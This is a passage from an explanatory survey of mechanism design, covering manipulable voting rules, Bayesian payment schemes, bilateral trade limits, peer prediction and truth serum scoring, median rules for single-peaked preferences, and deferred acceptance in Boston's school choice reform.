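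Berker and colleagues also proved that, among rules that treat voters equally and allow any option to win, none can guarantee a lower figure than the Borda count for every number of voters. This is a good argument for the Borda count when there are many voters and few options. But the figure measures only how powerful a lie can be, not how many voters will have reason to lie.

It also doesn't show how much harm lies do. In the plurality example, the last voter's lie gets the group Y, which 51 of the 101 voters prefer to X. But in the Borda example, the two supporters of A might expect the third voter to put A last and respond by reporting A, C, D, B. A and C would then tie on 6 points each. If the tie went to C, the group would get an option that all three voters like less than both A and B.

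### Making manipulation hard to compute

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, suggested that a rule could be safe in practice if finding a successful lie took too long. They first showed that many common rules don't offer this protection. A voter who knows the other votes can rank the option they want to win first, then fill each lower place with any option that can go there without stopping it from winning. If no option fits, no ranking will work. In the Borda example, the voter puts B first. Putting A second would make A beat B, so C goes second. Putting A third would make A tie with B, so D goes third and A last. The procedure takes few steps, and it also works for plurality and several other rules.

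It fails for a rule that chess federations have used to break ties in tournaments. The rule compares the options in pairs and scores each one by its wins minus its losses. If options tie for first, the winner is the one whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. Moving a favourite up can therefore help its rivals by raising the scores of options they have beaten. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a successful lie under this rule is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is always fast, and the time needed may grow exponentially with the number of options. Working out the winner is still easy. Their proof assumes the liar knows all the other votes, so the difficulty lies in the calculation.

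But an NP-complete problem can be easy in most practical cases. A voter can try all six possible rankings of three options, and a computer can try all 3.6 million or so rankings of ten. Manipulating instant-runoff voting is also NP-complete, yet *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) cites experiments by Toby Walsh that found it easy in practice, and concludes that hardness is an ineffective barrier in many settings. A voter who cannot find the best lie may also submit a rough one.

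### How often manipulation is possible

Other researchers tried to measure how often a profitable lie exists. They usually assumed that every voter is equally likely to have any ranking, independently of the others. Under this assumption, *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that a random lie by a random voter has more than a negligible chance of success, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or almost never elects one of the three options. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) proves a similar result for four or more options under rules that treat all the options alike. A liar could succeed often enough by randomly shuffling four neighbouring options in their ranking, so computational hardness cannot fully protect these rules from manipulation.

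Mossel and Rácz removed the condition that the rule must treat the options alike. With *n* voters and *k* ≥ 3 options, they proved that the share of possible sets of rankings in which someone can gain by lying is at least

*ε*¹⁵ / (10³⁹ *n*⁶⁷ *k*¹⁶⁶),

where the rule would have to give a different result for at least a share *ε* of all sets of rankings before it became impossible to manipulate.

For three voters and four options, the guaranteed share is less than one in 10¹⁷⁰. Mossel and Rácz say they did not try to make the bound tight. They wanted to show that opportunities to gain by lying do not become exponentially rare as the numbers of voters and options increase. The result matters for the theory of computation, but it gives almost no information about how often people in a real election could gain by lying. Berker and colleagues add that real preferences are often far from equally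 likely.

### Large populations

In a large enough group, one report rarely changes the outcome, so the gain from lying may be too small to matter. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) proposes a standard for market design based on this idea. In a large enough market, honesty must be nearly the best strategy for a participant who knows how likely each report is among the others but not what any of them will report. In effect, people who take prices as given should have no reason to lie.

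The standard distinguishes lies that stop being useful as a market grows from lies that remain useful. Suppose a seller has a thousand identical items for two thousand bidders who want one each. If all winners pay the highest losing bid, nobody gains by bidding low, whatever the size of the market. If they pay the lowest winning bid, a bidder can gain by lowering their bid only when it sets the price, which becomes less likely as the market grows. But if each winner pays their own bid, everyone who values an item well above the going price gains by bidding just over that price, even in a large market.

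Randomness can produce a similar effect in voting. Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, proved that every deterministic rule has a randomized rule close to it that is approximately strategyproof. According to *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014), Birrell and Pass's approach can limit the expected gain from a lie to around 1/*n* with *n* voters, but Gibbard's impossibility result applies again if the gain must shrink faster than 1/*n*².

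A small gain from lying is more reassuring in a market than in an election. Someone buying one of a thousand items still cares a great deal about their own purchase, so they can easily ignore a tiny gain from lying. In a large election, a supporter of a hopeless third candidate gains little by voting for one of the leaders, but even less by voting honestly.

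## 1979–2005: honesty that rests on beliefs about other people

VCG payments usually leave a surplus or a deficit, and strategyproof rules without payments are even more limited. A mechanism can be efficient and balance its budget if it only has to be Bayesian incentive compatible, meaning that honesty is best on average.

### Paying people for their expected effect on others

D’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), worked out the payments. Their mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value, as VCG does. It then calculates how much value the others can expect to get, given one person's report. For person 1, who reports *r₁*, this amount is

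*g₁(r₁) = E[v₂(y) + … + vₙ(y)],*

where *y* is the outcome that follows from *r₁* and honest reports by everyone else, and *E* averages over the preferences the others might have. Person 1 receives this amount and pays an equal share of the matching amounts for the other people:

*t₁ = g₁(r₁) − [g₂(r₂) + … + gₙ(rₙ)] / (n − 1).*

Economists call this the expected-externality mechanism, an externality being one person's effect on others.

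Person 1 cannot change the second part of the formula. The rest of their payoff is their own value for the outcome plus the others' expected value, which together make up expected social welfare. An honest report leads the mechanism to maximise this sum, so no other report does better on average. The budget balances because each *g* is paid to one person and the charge for it is split among the other *n* − 1.

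VCG payments cannot balance in this way because they depend on the others' actual reports. If Ben had to help fund a payment to Ana that rose with his reported value, he could pay less by reporting a lower value. In the expected-externality mechanism, Ana's payment depends on her report and on general beliefs about Ben, so Ben can fund it without his report affecting its size.

Suppose Ana and Ben are neighbours deciding whether to build a street lamp, and have agreed how to split the cost. After paying their share, each would be either 30 better off or 20 worse off, with equal probability, and neither knows the other's figure. Building the lamp is efficient unless both would be worse off.

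If Ana reports 30, they build the lamp whatever Ben reports, and it is worth 5 to him on average. If she reports −20, they build it only when Ben reports 30, which is worth 15 to him on average. Ben pays Ana 5 in the first case and 15 in the second, and she pays him by the same rule for his report. When Ana would gain 30 and Ben would lose 20, she receives 5 and pays 15, so Ben gets a net payment of 10. Under VCG she would pay 20 and Ben could not receive it, so together they would give up 20 for a lamp worth 10 to them combined.

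If the lamp is worth 30 to Ana, honesty gets her the lamp and a payment of 5, a total of 35 before she pays Ben. If she thinks Ben is equally likely to want the lamp or not, she expects claiming −20 to get her a payment of 15 and the lamp half the time, an average of 30, so honesty is better. But if she thinks the chance that he wants it is above two thirds, she does better by claiming −20 and relying on his report to get the lamp built. If she is certain he wants it, lying gains her 10.

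D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's formula assumes that people's beliefs about others do not depend on their own preferences, and that everybody knows what everybody believes. They call this condition very restrictive, and prove that balanced, efficient mechanisms also exist under a weaker one. Such mechanisms exist for almost any beliefs when there are three or more people, but *Incentives and the Existence of Pareto-Optimal Revelation Mechanisms*, by d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, shows that with two people there are whole ranges of beliefs for which none exists.

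### When people can refuse to take part

A neighbour who would lose 20 from the lamp receives 15 for her report, pays 10 on average for Ben's, and loses 10 on average from the lamp. She expects to end up 5 worse off than if nobody had proposed a lamp. *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* (D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, 1979) gives a two-person example in which one person ends up 13 worse off than under the status quo and the other 53 better off. A town can compel its residents to take part, but a buyer and a seller can refuse.

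Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that voluntary trade generally cannot be efficient when the buyer and seller of a single object each know only their own value for it. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range. If the ranges overlap, no Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism can make every worthwhile sale unless somebody subsidises the mechanism or one of the traders sometimes expects to lose by taking part. By the revelation principle, this applies to every form of haggling.

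If the buyer's value *b* and the seller's value *s* are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, *b* exceeds *s* half the time. The gap is then 1/3 on average, so full efficiency would yield an expected gain of 1/6.

The mechanism cannot let the traders keep just any share of this gain. A buyer with a high value can pretend to have a lower one, and the mechanism has to leave her enough to make that unattractive. Allowing a sale between *b* and *s* makes lying more tempting for every buyer whose value is above *b*, a fraction 1 − *b* of all buyers, and for every seller whose value is below *s*, a fraction *s* of all sellers. When Myerson and Satterthwaite's condition is applied to this case, a sale with a gap of *d* = *b* − *s* creates *d* in value but obliges the mechanism to leave the traders with

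*(1 − b) + s = 1 − d.*

Across all sales, the value created must cover what the traders have to keep. This requires an average gap of at least 1/2 between the buyer's and seller's values, but under full efficiency the average gap is only 1/3. An outsider would have to contribute 1/6 on average, equal to the entire expected gain from trade.

The best feasible mechanism excludes the sales with the smallest gaps, which create the least value and require the largest incentives for honest reporting. If it allows only sales with a gap of at least *k*, the average gap is *k* + (1 − *k*)/3, which equals 1/2 when *k* is 1/4. The traders then make a sale 9 times in 32, for an expected gain of 9/64, about 84 per cent of the gain under full efficiency.

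A simple form of haggling gets the same result. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a game in which a buyer and a seller simultaneously name prices and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In one equilibrium the seller asks for two thirds of his value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two thirds of hers plus 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.3 asks for 0.45 and a buyer with a value of 0.5 offers about 0.42, so they miss a sale that would have benefited both. Neither is honest, but no other voluntary procedure would do better on average. A broker maximising his own profit would do worse for them, since he would allow a sale only when the buyer's value exceeded the seller's by at least 1/2.

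The theorem requires continuous ranges of values. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. Even a small chance of each value in between makes full efficiency impossible again. The loss can be greater for other distributions than in the uniform case, but Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best feasible mechanism always achieves at least half the gain from full efficiency, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Researchers had previously known only that the guarantee lay between about 32 and 74 per cent.

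Who owns the object at the start also matters. Suppose two flatmates own a sofa equally, and each values it at between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. They report their values, and the one with the higher report takes the sofa and pays the other a third of that report. Honesty is best on average, the sofa always goes to the person who values it more, and both expect to do better than if they kept their half shares. Sellers want to overstate their value and buyers want to understate it, but neither flatmate knows in advance whether they will sell or buy.

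### Using correlated preferences to take everything

A designer can also use participants' beliefs to his own advantage. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Crémer and McLean (1988) studied auctions in which bidders can infer something about each other's values from their own. They showed that the seller can often use this to earn as much, on average, as if he knew every bidder's value.

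Suppose two bidders each value an object at either 10 or 20, with equal probability, and there is a 3/4 chance that their values are the same. In a second-price auction, a bidder who values it at 10 gains nothing. A bidder who values it at 20 gains 10 if the other values it at 10, which has a 1/4 chance, so she expects to gain 2.50.

The seller now adds a side bet as a condition of entry. Each bidder receives 1.25 if the other bids 10 and pays 3.75 if the other bids 20. A bidder who values the object at 10 thinks the other probably does too, and expects to break even on the bet. A bidder who values it at 20 expects to lose 2.50 on the bet, which is all she expected to gain from the auction. Both are just willing to enter, and the seller collects the object's full value on average. Honest bidding remains the best strategy because a bidder's own bid doesn't affect her side bet.

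The bets can become much larger than the value of the object. If the chance that the values match is 51 per cent instead of 75, each bidder has to pay about 125 when the other bids 20, for an object worth at most 20. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) cites a proof that full extraction fails if bidders dislike risk or cannot pay large losses. The bets also give bidders a reason to find out about each other. A bidder who learned that her rival was at 20 would know she was about to pay 3.75 for nothing, and would stay out of the auction. Laohakunakorn studies how sellers fare when buyers can investigate each other like this.

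A deeper objection is that the seller can take all of the bidders' surplus only because a bidder's beliefs reveal her value. Anyone who puts the chance of a high-value rival at 3/4 must have a high value herself. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, trace the result to this feature. If two bidders could have the same beliefs but different values, the seller could not use side bets to charge them different amounts.

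The side bet shows that a strategyproof mechanism can still depend on beliefs, since the seller needs them to set the bet. Kushnir proved that when preferences are correlated, any Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism has a strategyproof counterpart that gives each person the same expected utility as the original, whatever their preferences, and produces at least as much social welfare. In such cases, the weaker standard of Bayesian incentive compatibility is useful mainly when the budget has to balance every time and not just on average.

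### Wilson's objection and robust design

In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson argued that theorists were assuming too much shared knowledge. Participants may well know the rules of an auction, but they rarely know the probabilities that others assign to their preferences, and neither does the designer. For example, the street lamp payments of 5 and 15 are correct only if each neighbour wants the lamp with probability 1/2 and both believe this.

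Bergemann and Morris, in *Robust mechanism design* (2005), asked what a designer can achieve without such assumptions, when people may have any beliefs about each other's preferences, about each other's beliefs, and so on. They compared mechanisms that work for all such beliefs with mechanisms that are ex post incentive compatible, meaning that nobody would regret an honest report after learning everyone's information, as long as the others were honest too. When people know their own values, this condition is equivalent to strategyproofness.

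Bergemann and Morris proved that the two requirements are equivalent if the designer wants one particular outcome for each set of preferences, or can use payments without restriction. A designer who wants efficiency but doesn't trust anyone's beliefs then has to use VCG-style payments. The equivalence can fail when the budget has to balance, so a mechanism that also responds to people's beliefs may achieve more. But even such a mechanism cannot always achieve efficiency. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, studies a public good when a common shock affects everyone's preferences. A generalised version of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's mechanism is efficient and balances the budget, but no mechanism can do both and also satisfy even a weak form of robustness.

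A mechanism that doesn't rely on traders' beliefs may lose little of the efficient gain. In the uniform example, a broker could post a price of 1/2 and let the traders accept or refuse. This is strategyproof, and Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, calculate that it yields 1/8, or three quarters of the efficient gain. The best Bayesian mechanism adds only another 9 per cent of the efficient gain, and it requires both traders to have correct beliefs about each other. Kang and Vondrák also prove that when both values come from the same distribution, a price equal to the average value always achieves at least half the efficient gain. The broker needs to know only that average. However, a fixed price can prevent some trades that would produce large gains. A seller at 0.55 and a buyer at 0.95 would not trade at 1/2, although they would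 under the best Bayesian mechanism.

### When one person's information changes another's value

So far, each person has known what an outcome is worth to them. But the value of drilling rights depends on how much oil is in the ground, which a rival may know more about. In *Interdependent Values I* (Goldner, 2023), each bidder has a private piece of information, and a publicly known formula turns everyone's information into a value for each bidder.

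VCG payments no longer work in this setting. Suppose Ana has tested the ground and Ben has not. If her test result is *x*, the rights are worth *x* million dollars to her and *x*/2 + 3 million to Ben. If the result is 10, the rights are worth 10 to her and 8 to him, so she wins and pays 8. If she reports 7 instead, the mechanism calculates Ben's value as 6.5, and she still wins but pays only 6.5. Her report changes the price she pays, so the mechanism fails the menu test.

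The designer can repair this case by charging Ana 6, the value at which she and Ben would tie. The repair fails if Ana has two separate pieces of information, such as the amount of oil and her drilling cost. Suppose Ben's drilling cost is known to be 4. If the oil is worth 16 and Ana's cost is 6, the rights are worth 10 to her and 12 to Ben, so Ben should get them. If the oil is worth 12 and her cost is 2, the rights are still worth 10 to her but only 8 to Ben, so she should get them.

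Ana cares only about her own 10, so she has the same preference in both cases. She will report both honestly only if winning costs her exactly 10 more than losing, which makes her indifferent. But if the oil were worth 1 more in both cases, the same argument would require a difference of exactly 11, and no price can meet both requirements. Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu proved in 2001 that, more generally, when people have several pieces of information and some of that information affects other people's values, efficient mechanisms are not even Bayesian incentive compatible, except in special cases.

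### Answers that nobody can check

Sometimes a designer only wants to know what people think, such as whether they liked a restaurant. There is no right answer to check their reports against, and people with nothing to gain from lying may also have no reason to answer carefully. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which pays each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's.

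Suppose a restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad, and that 80 per cent of visitors like a good one and 40 per cent like a bad one. If Ana liked her meal, the restaurant is probably good, and the chance that another visitor liked it is 2/3. If she disliked her meal, the chance is 1/2. The system takes her report, works out the probability it implies for each answer another visitor might give, and then looks at that visitor's report. Her score is

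*ln P(the other visitor's report, given Ana's report).*

If Ana says she liked it, she scores ln(2/3), or −0.41, when the other visitor agrees and ln(1/3), or −1.10, when they don't. If she says she disliked it, she scores ln(1/2), or −0.69, in either case. The system can add a fixed amount to keep payments positive.

If she liked the meal, she averages −0.637 by being honest and −0.693 by lying. If she disliked it, she averages −0.693 by being honest and −0.752 by lying. Honesty is better in both cases, provided the other visitor is honest. This holds in general because a logarithmic score is highest on average when the forecast matches what the person believes.

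Honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If all visitors say they liked the restaurant, whatever they thought of it, each always scores −0.41, which is more than honest visitors get on average. Nobody gains by deviating, and the reports contain no information. Everyone saying they disliked it is also an equilibrium, though the scores are lower.

Peer prediction also requires the system to know the probabilities, which is the kind of knowledge Wilson doubted designers have. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks respondents for them instead. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. Someone who gives answer *k* scores

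*ln(xₖ / yₖ) + α Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ).*

Here *xⱼ* is the share of people who give answer *j*, *pⱼ* is the share this person predicted, and *yₖ* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer *k*. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions, and the positive number *α* sets its weight.

Suppose the restaurant is good, there are many visitors, and all of them are honest. 80 per cent say they liked it. Those who liked it predict that 2/3 of visitors will say so, and the others predict 1/2. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 0.63 for "liked" and 0.36 for "disliked". An answer of "liked" therefore scores ln(0.80/0.63), or 0.24, and "disliked" scores ln(0.20/0.36), or −0.59. If the restaurant is bad, "liked" scores −0.34 and "disliked" scores 0.34. A visitor who enjoyed the meal thinks the restaurant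 is good with probability 2/3, so she expects 0.05 from an honest answer and −0.28 from a false one.

Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium in large groups whose members start from the same beliefs and update them correctly. He also proved that no other equilibrium gives a higher average on the first part of the score. When everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, they all score zero. But if everyone swapped "liked" and "disliked", in both their answers and their predictions, they would score as well as if they were honest.

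Tests on people have had mixed results. In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. They told some that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by Prelec's score. In that group 1.7 per cent admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6 per cent of the others. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, but being told that honesty would increase the donation may have mattered more than the formula. In 2014 Xi Alice Gao and colleagues had online participants play a peer prediction game repeatedly. The players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, while most people who played without the scores were honest.

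Both methods reward honesty only in people who don't care what their answers lead to. If the restaurant system pays $100 for each point of score, Ana gains less than $6 on average by being honest. If she disliked her meal, but her brother owns the restaurant and a good review is worth $20 to her, she will lie. To stop her, the system would have to pay about $340 per point, and her payment for a positive review would then vary by about $235 depending on what one stranger said.

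*Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford text on learning from human preferences, covers peer prediction and notes that people who label data for language models may answer strategically if they expect to benefit. Paying labelers by peer-prediction scores would keep them honest only if they stood to lose more by misreporting than their stake in the model's behaviour was worth, and the designer would first have to find out how large that stake was.

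## 1980–2005: truthful rules without money for limited kinds of choice

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies only when people may rank the options in any order. When some orders make no sense, as with temperatures in the shared flat, a rule can be strategyproof without payments or a dictator.

### The median rule

When options lie along a line, a person's preferences are single-peaked if they have one favourite and, between any two options on the same side of it, prefer the nearer one. The definition doesn't restrict how they compare options on opposite sides. If Ana's ideal temperature is 18 degrees, she must prefer 20 to 25, but she may prefer 16 to 19 or 19 to 16.

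Suppose the assistant in the flat sets the heating to the middle answer instead of the average. Ana, Ben and Cara honestly answer 18, 20 and 25, so the flat is heated to 20 degrees. Cara would get 20 with any answer from 20 upwards, so she gains nothing by exaggerating, and an answer below 20 would make the flat colder. Ana can't make the flat colder by giving a lower answer, and an answer above 20 would make it warmer. Ben already has his ideal temperature. Given the others' answers, Cara's menu runs from 18 to 20 degrees, and an honest answer gets her the best temperature on it.

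Duncan Black, who introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948, showed that the middle option also wins a majority vote against any other option. Ana and Ben prefer 20 to anything warmer, and Ben and Cara prefer it to anything colder.

In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) worked out which other rules are strategyproof when people report only their favourites. If such a rule treats all *n* people alike, it takes the median of their reports and *n* + 1 fixed votes, which the designer chooses in advance. If it is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no other option would be better for someone and worse for nobody, it needs only *n* − 1 fixed votes.

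A Pareto efficient rule for the three flatmates therefore has two fixed votes. If one is at 15 and the other at 30, they cancel out and leave the ordinary median. If both are at 15, the lowest answer always wins. If both are at 21, the flat stays at 21 unless all three want it warmer or all three want it colder, in which case it moves to the ideal of whoever wants the smallest change. A rule with four fixed votes, all at 21, is also strategyproof, but it is useless because the flat stays at 21 even when everyone would like 19.

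A rule that can treat people differently needs a number for every possible group of people, including the empty one. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, gives Moulin's formula for the outcome:

*min over all groups S of max(a_S, the highest report in S).*

The number *a_S* is the highest temperature the flat can be set to if every member of group *S* answers low enough. For three flatmates, the formula needs eight such numbers. If *a_S* is 15 for every group of two or more and 30 for the others, the formula gives the median. If it is 15 for every group that contains Ana and 30 for the others, she is a dictator. Weymark also shows that every strategyproof and Pareto efficient rule for single-peaked preferences depends only on people's favourites, so Moulin lost little by ignoring the rest of their rankings.

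The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how far away the extreme answers are, even when the distance matters. If Cara were ill and badly needed 25 degrees, she would still get 20. (Some researchers have since proposed medians of learned rewards for training language models on feedback from people who disagree.) Preferences along a line are also not always single-peaked. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) gives the example of siting a prison, where someone who lives halfway along a road may prefer either end of it to anywhere near the middle.

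### Several decisions at once

The flatmates may also need to set the humidity. The assistant could take the median temperature and, separately, the median humidity. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) extends its results for one dimension to several when preferences are separable, meaning that what a person wants in one decision does not depend on the outcome of the others.

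Without that condition, people can gain by lying when the medians are taken separately. Suppose Cara's favorite combination is 25 degrees in dry air, but in humid air she wants only 20 degrees. Ana and Ben both ask for humid air, so the air will be humid whatever Cara says. If Ana asks for 18 degrees and Ben for 24, Cara's honest answer of 25 makes the flat 24 degrees. If she answers 20 instead, the flat will be 20 degrees, which she prefers in humid air.

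Separable preferences keep the rule strategyproof, but everyone may prefer a different outcome to the one it picks. Suppose the flatmates are deciding how much to spend on plants, games and films, and each wants to spend 90 euros on a different item and nothing on the others. All three medians are zero, so they buy nothing. If each flatmate judges an outcome by its straight-line distance from their ideal, they would all rather spend 30 euros on each item, which is about 73 from every ideal instead of 90. If they had to spend exactly 90 euros in total, the medians would not be a possible outcome, because they add up to zero.

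### Deferred acceptance

Designers can also get around the theorem when people care only about what they themselves receive. A student usually cares which school she gets, but not where strangers go. Many school districts ask families to rank schools, and the districts give each student a priority at each school based on factors such as living nearby or having a sibling there.

Until 2005, Boston assigned students to schools in rounds. In the first round, each school considered only the students who had ranked it first and admitted them in order of priority until it was full. Those places were final. In the second round, schools with places left considered the remaining students who had ranked them second, and so on.

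Suppose schools A, B and C have one place each. Students 1 and 2 rank them A, B, C, and student 3 ranks them B, A, C. School A gives priority to student 1, then 2, then 3, and school B to student 2, then 3, then 1. If everyone is honest, A admits student 1 and B admits student 3 in the first round. Student 2 has the highest priority at B, but B is full by the time it considers her, so she ends up at C. If she had ranked B first, B would have admitted her.

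David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published deferred acceptance in 1962. No place is final until the procedure ends:

1. Each student applies to her first choice.
2. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected student applies to the next school on her list. The schools compare new applicants with those they are already keeping, and again keep the ones with the highest priority.
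4. When no school rejects anyone, or the rejected students have no schools left to try, the provisional places become final.

In the example, students 1 and 2 apply to A, which keeps student 1. Student 2 then applies to B, which keeps her and rejects student 3. Student 3 applies to A, which rejects the application because student 1 has priority, and then goes to C. Student 2 gets B by reporting her preferences honestly.

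The result is always stable, meaning that no student would rather be at a school that has a free place or has admitted someone with lower priority. Every student likes it at least as much as any other stable matching. Rees-Jones and Shorrer (2023) recount in *Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design* that Lester Dubins and David Freedman (1981) and Alvin Roth (1982) established that the procedure is also strategyproof for students.

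One proof relies on the fact that, for any given set of lists and priorities, the same students get places in every stable matching. Suppose student 2 could get school X with a false list but would get something worse by being honest. The matching that her false list produces would also be stable if she listed only X, since she gets X. If she instead submitted her honest list cut off just below X, every school on it would reject her and she would get no place. This matching would also be stable if she listed only X, because X is full of students with higher priority. She would then have a place in one stable matching and none in another for the same lists, which is impossible.

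The proof works only if students can list every school they would accept. If a district caps the list, as Boston did at five schools, a student may have to use a slot on a safe school.

Schools with preferences can still gain by lying. Suppose student 1 prefers A and student 2 prefers B, but A prefers student 2 and B prefers student 1. If all report truthfully, both students get their first choice. If A pretends that student 1 is unacceptable, student 1 applies to B, which drops student 2 for her, and student 2 then applies to A. When the schools make the offers, students can gain by lying, though a school with one place cannot. American medical graduates could gain this way because their clearinghouse produced the same matching as deferred acceptance with the hospitals making offers. No stable rule is strategyproof for schools that admit several students, even if the schools make the offers,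 according to Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*. This did not matter in Boston, where the district set the priorities and only families reported preferences.

### Why Boston changed its rule

Boston's officials began discussing the problem with economists in 2003, after a newspaper story about the old rule's flaws. They were willing to believe that families were misreporting, but wanted evidence from their own records. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues looked at the lists for the 2001–02 school year. They found that 151 applicants had ranked the Lyndon, a popular elementary school, first and only 45 had ranked it second, which suggests that many families knew it would fill up in the first round. In its guide, the city advised parents to consider less popular schools if they wanted a better chance of their "first choice". A parents'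 group in the west of the city advised its members either to put a less popular school first or to put a popular one first and a safe one second.

Other families used less effective strategies. Among elementary school applicants, 391 listed two oversubscribed schools as their top choices without special priority at the first, and 29 per cent of them got no school they had listed. The researchers also took 159 applicants who had got none of their choices and, one applicant at a time, removed the oversubscribed schools from the top of the list while leaving everyone else's list unchanged. This would have got 64 per cent of them a school they had listed. Nobody could observe families' true preferences, so these figures show missed opportunities and not the full harm done by the rule.

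In May 2005 the superintendent, Thomas Payzant, recommended a strategyproof rule, so that families could safely list their true choices and the district would learn which schools they wanted. He also argued that it would be fairer to parents who did not strategise, or did so badly. That July the School Committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance rather than top trading cycles, a strategyproof and Pareto efficient rule under which students in effect trade their priorities. Payzant thought top trading cycles was harder to explain, and noted the argument that students should not be able to trade a priority they had earned by having a sibling at a school.

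In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) model the fairness argument with some honest families and some strategic ones. In equilibrium, the old rule works as if each honest student had lower priority than every strategic student at all schools except her first choice. If the strategic families reach their best equilibrium, each does at least as well as under deferred acceptance. This may be why the leader of the parents' group asked the city to keep the old rule. But if every family were strategic, none could do better in equilibrium than under deferred acceptance.

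Honest families do not always lose under the Boston rule. In the example, student 3 gets B under this rule only because student 2 is also honest. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, proved that in large random markets where many students share the same priority, many honest students can prefer the Boston rule while many strategic students prefer deferred acceptance. The objection that the Boston rule makes parents strategize is therefore a stronger argument for replacing it than a prediction about which parents will do better under it.

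### What honest rankings cost

Keep the three students' rankings but change the priorities, so that A favours student 3, then 1, then 2, and B favours student 1, then 2, then 3. Deferred acceptance now runs as follows:

| Step | Applications | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 to A, 3 to B | 2 by A |
| 2 | 2 to B | 3 by B |
| 3 | 3 to A | 1 by A |
| 4 | 1 to B | 2 by B |
| 5 | 2 to C | nobody |

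Student 1 ends up at B and student 3 at A, although each would rather have the other's place. A swap would help both and leave student 2 at C. Deferred acceptance rules out the swap because student 2 has priority over student 3 at B.

Ortega and Arribillaga (2026), in *Justifiable Priority Violations*, point out that at least one student, here student 2, cannot gain from any matching that improves on deferred acceptance. *The Large and Likely Inefficiency of Stable Matching Mechanisms* (2024) proves that if preferences are independent and uniformly random, the share of such students shrinks to zero as the market grows. That is an extreme case, because real families tend to want the same schools. In New York's 2006–07 high school match, about 4,300 students could have had a school they preferred without anyone else losing out, according to earlier research cited by Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and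 Kesten (2024) in *School Choice with Consent*.

In 2015, an Amsterdam court refused to let students remedy this by swapping school places afterwards. It reasoned that a swap could let a student jump ahead of someone with a better lottery number, and that students who expected to swap would ask for popular schools they did not want, so that they could trade those places.

Kesten (2010), in *School Choice with Consent*, proposed asking students in advance whether they would waive any priority that makes no difference to their own place. His efficiency-adjusted version first runs deferred acceptance. It then looks for students whom a school provisionally kept, rejecting someone else as a result, and later rejected too, as happened to student 2 at B. The procedure finds the last step at which a school rejected such a student who had agreed to the waiver, deletes that school from her list and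 runs deferred acceptance again. It repeats this until no such cases remain. With B gone from her list, student 2 goes straight to C after A rejects her, student 1 keeps A and student 3 keeps B. Agreeing to the waiver never gives a student a worse place.

The adjusted rule is not strategyproof, however. Suppose student 1's true ranking is A, C, B. If she reports it, student 3 displaces her from A in the first run and she goes to C. Her application made A reject student 2 without getting her a place there, so the procedure deletes A from her list. Students 2 and 3 then get their first choices, while she stays at C. If she falsely reports A, B, C, the procedure runs as in the last paragraph and she gets A. The lie is risky, because if student 2 had not agreed to the waiver, student 1 would have ended up at B, her last choice.

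No other adjustment can avoid this. Suppose a rule never leaves anyone worse off than deferred acceptance, and gives some student a place at school X, which she prefers to her place under deferred acceptance. Now suppose instead that she would accept only X, and everything else is unchanged. If she is honest, deferred acceptance leaves her without a place. Any matching that improves on deferred acceptance places the same students, so the new rule leaves her out too. She could get X by submitting her original list. Designers must therefore weigh the wasted places against the risk of lying. That risk may be modest in practice, since people in an experiment by Cerrone and colleagues were more honest under Kesten's rule than under deferred acceptance.

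Kesten's rule also depends on enough students agreeing to have their priorities overridden. Ortega and Arribillaga suggest overriding a student's priority without consent if the student either gains from the change or could not have gained from any improvement on deferred acceptance. Student 2 could not have gained, so their test would allow students 1 and 3 to swap. It can still block some improvements, because it requires consent from students who gain nothing from the chosen change but could have gained from a different one.

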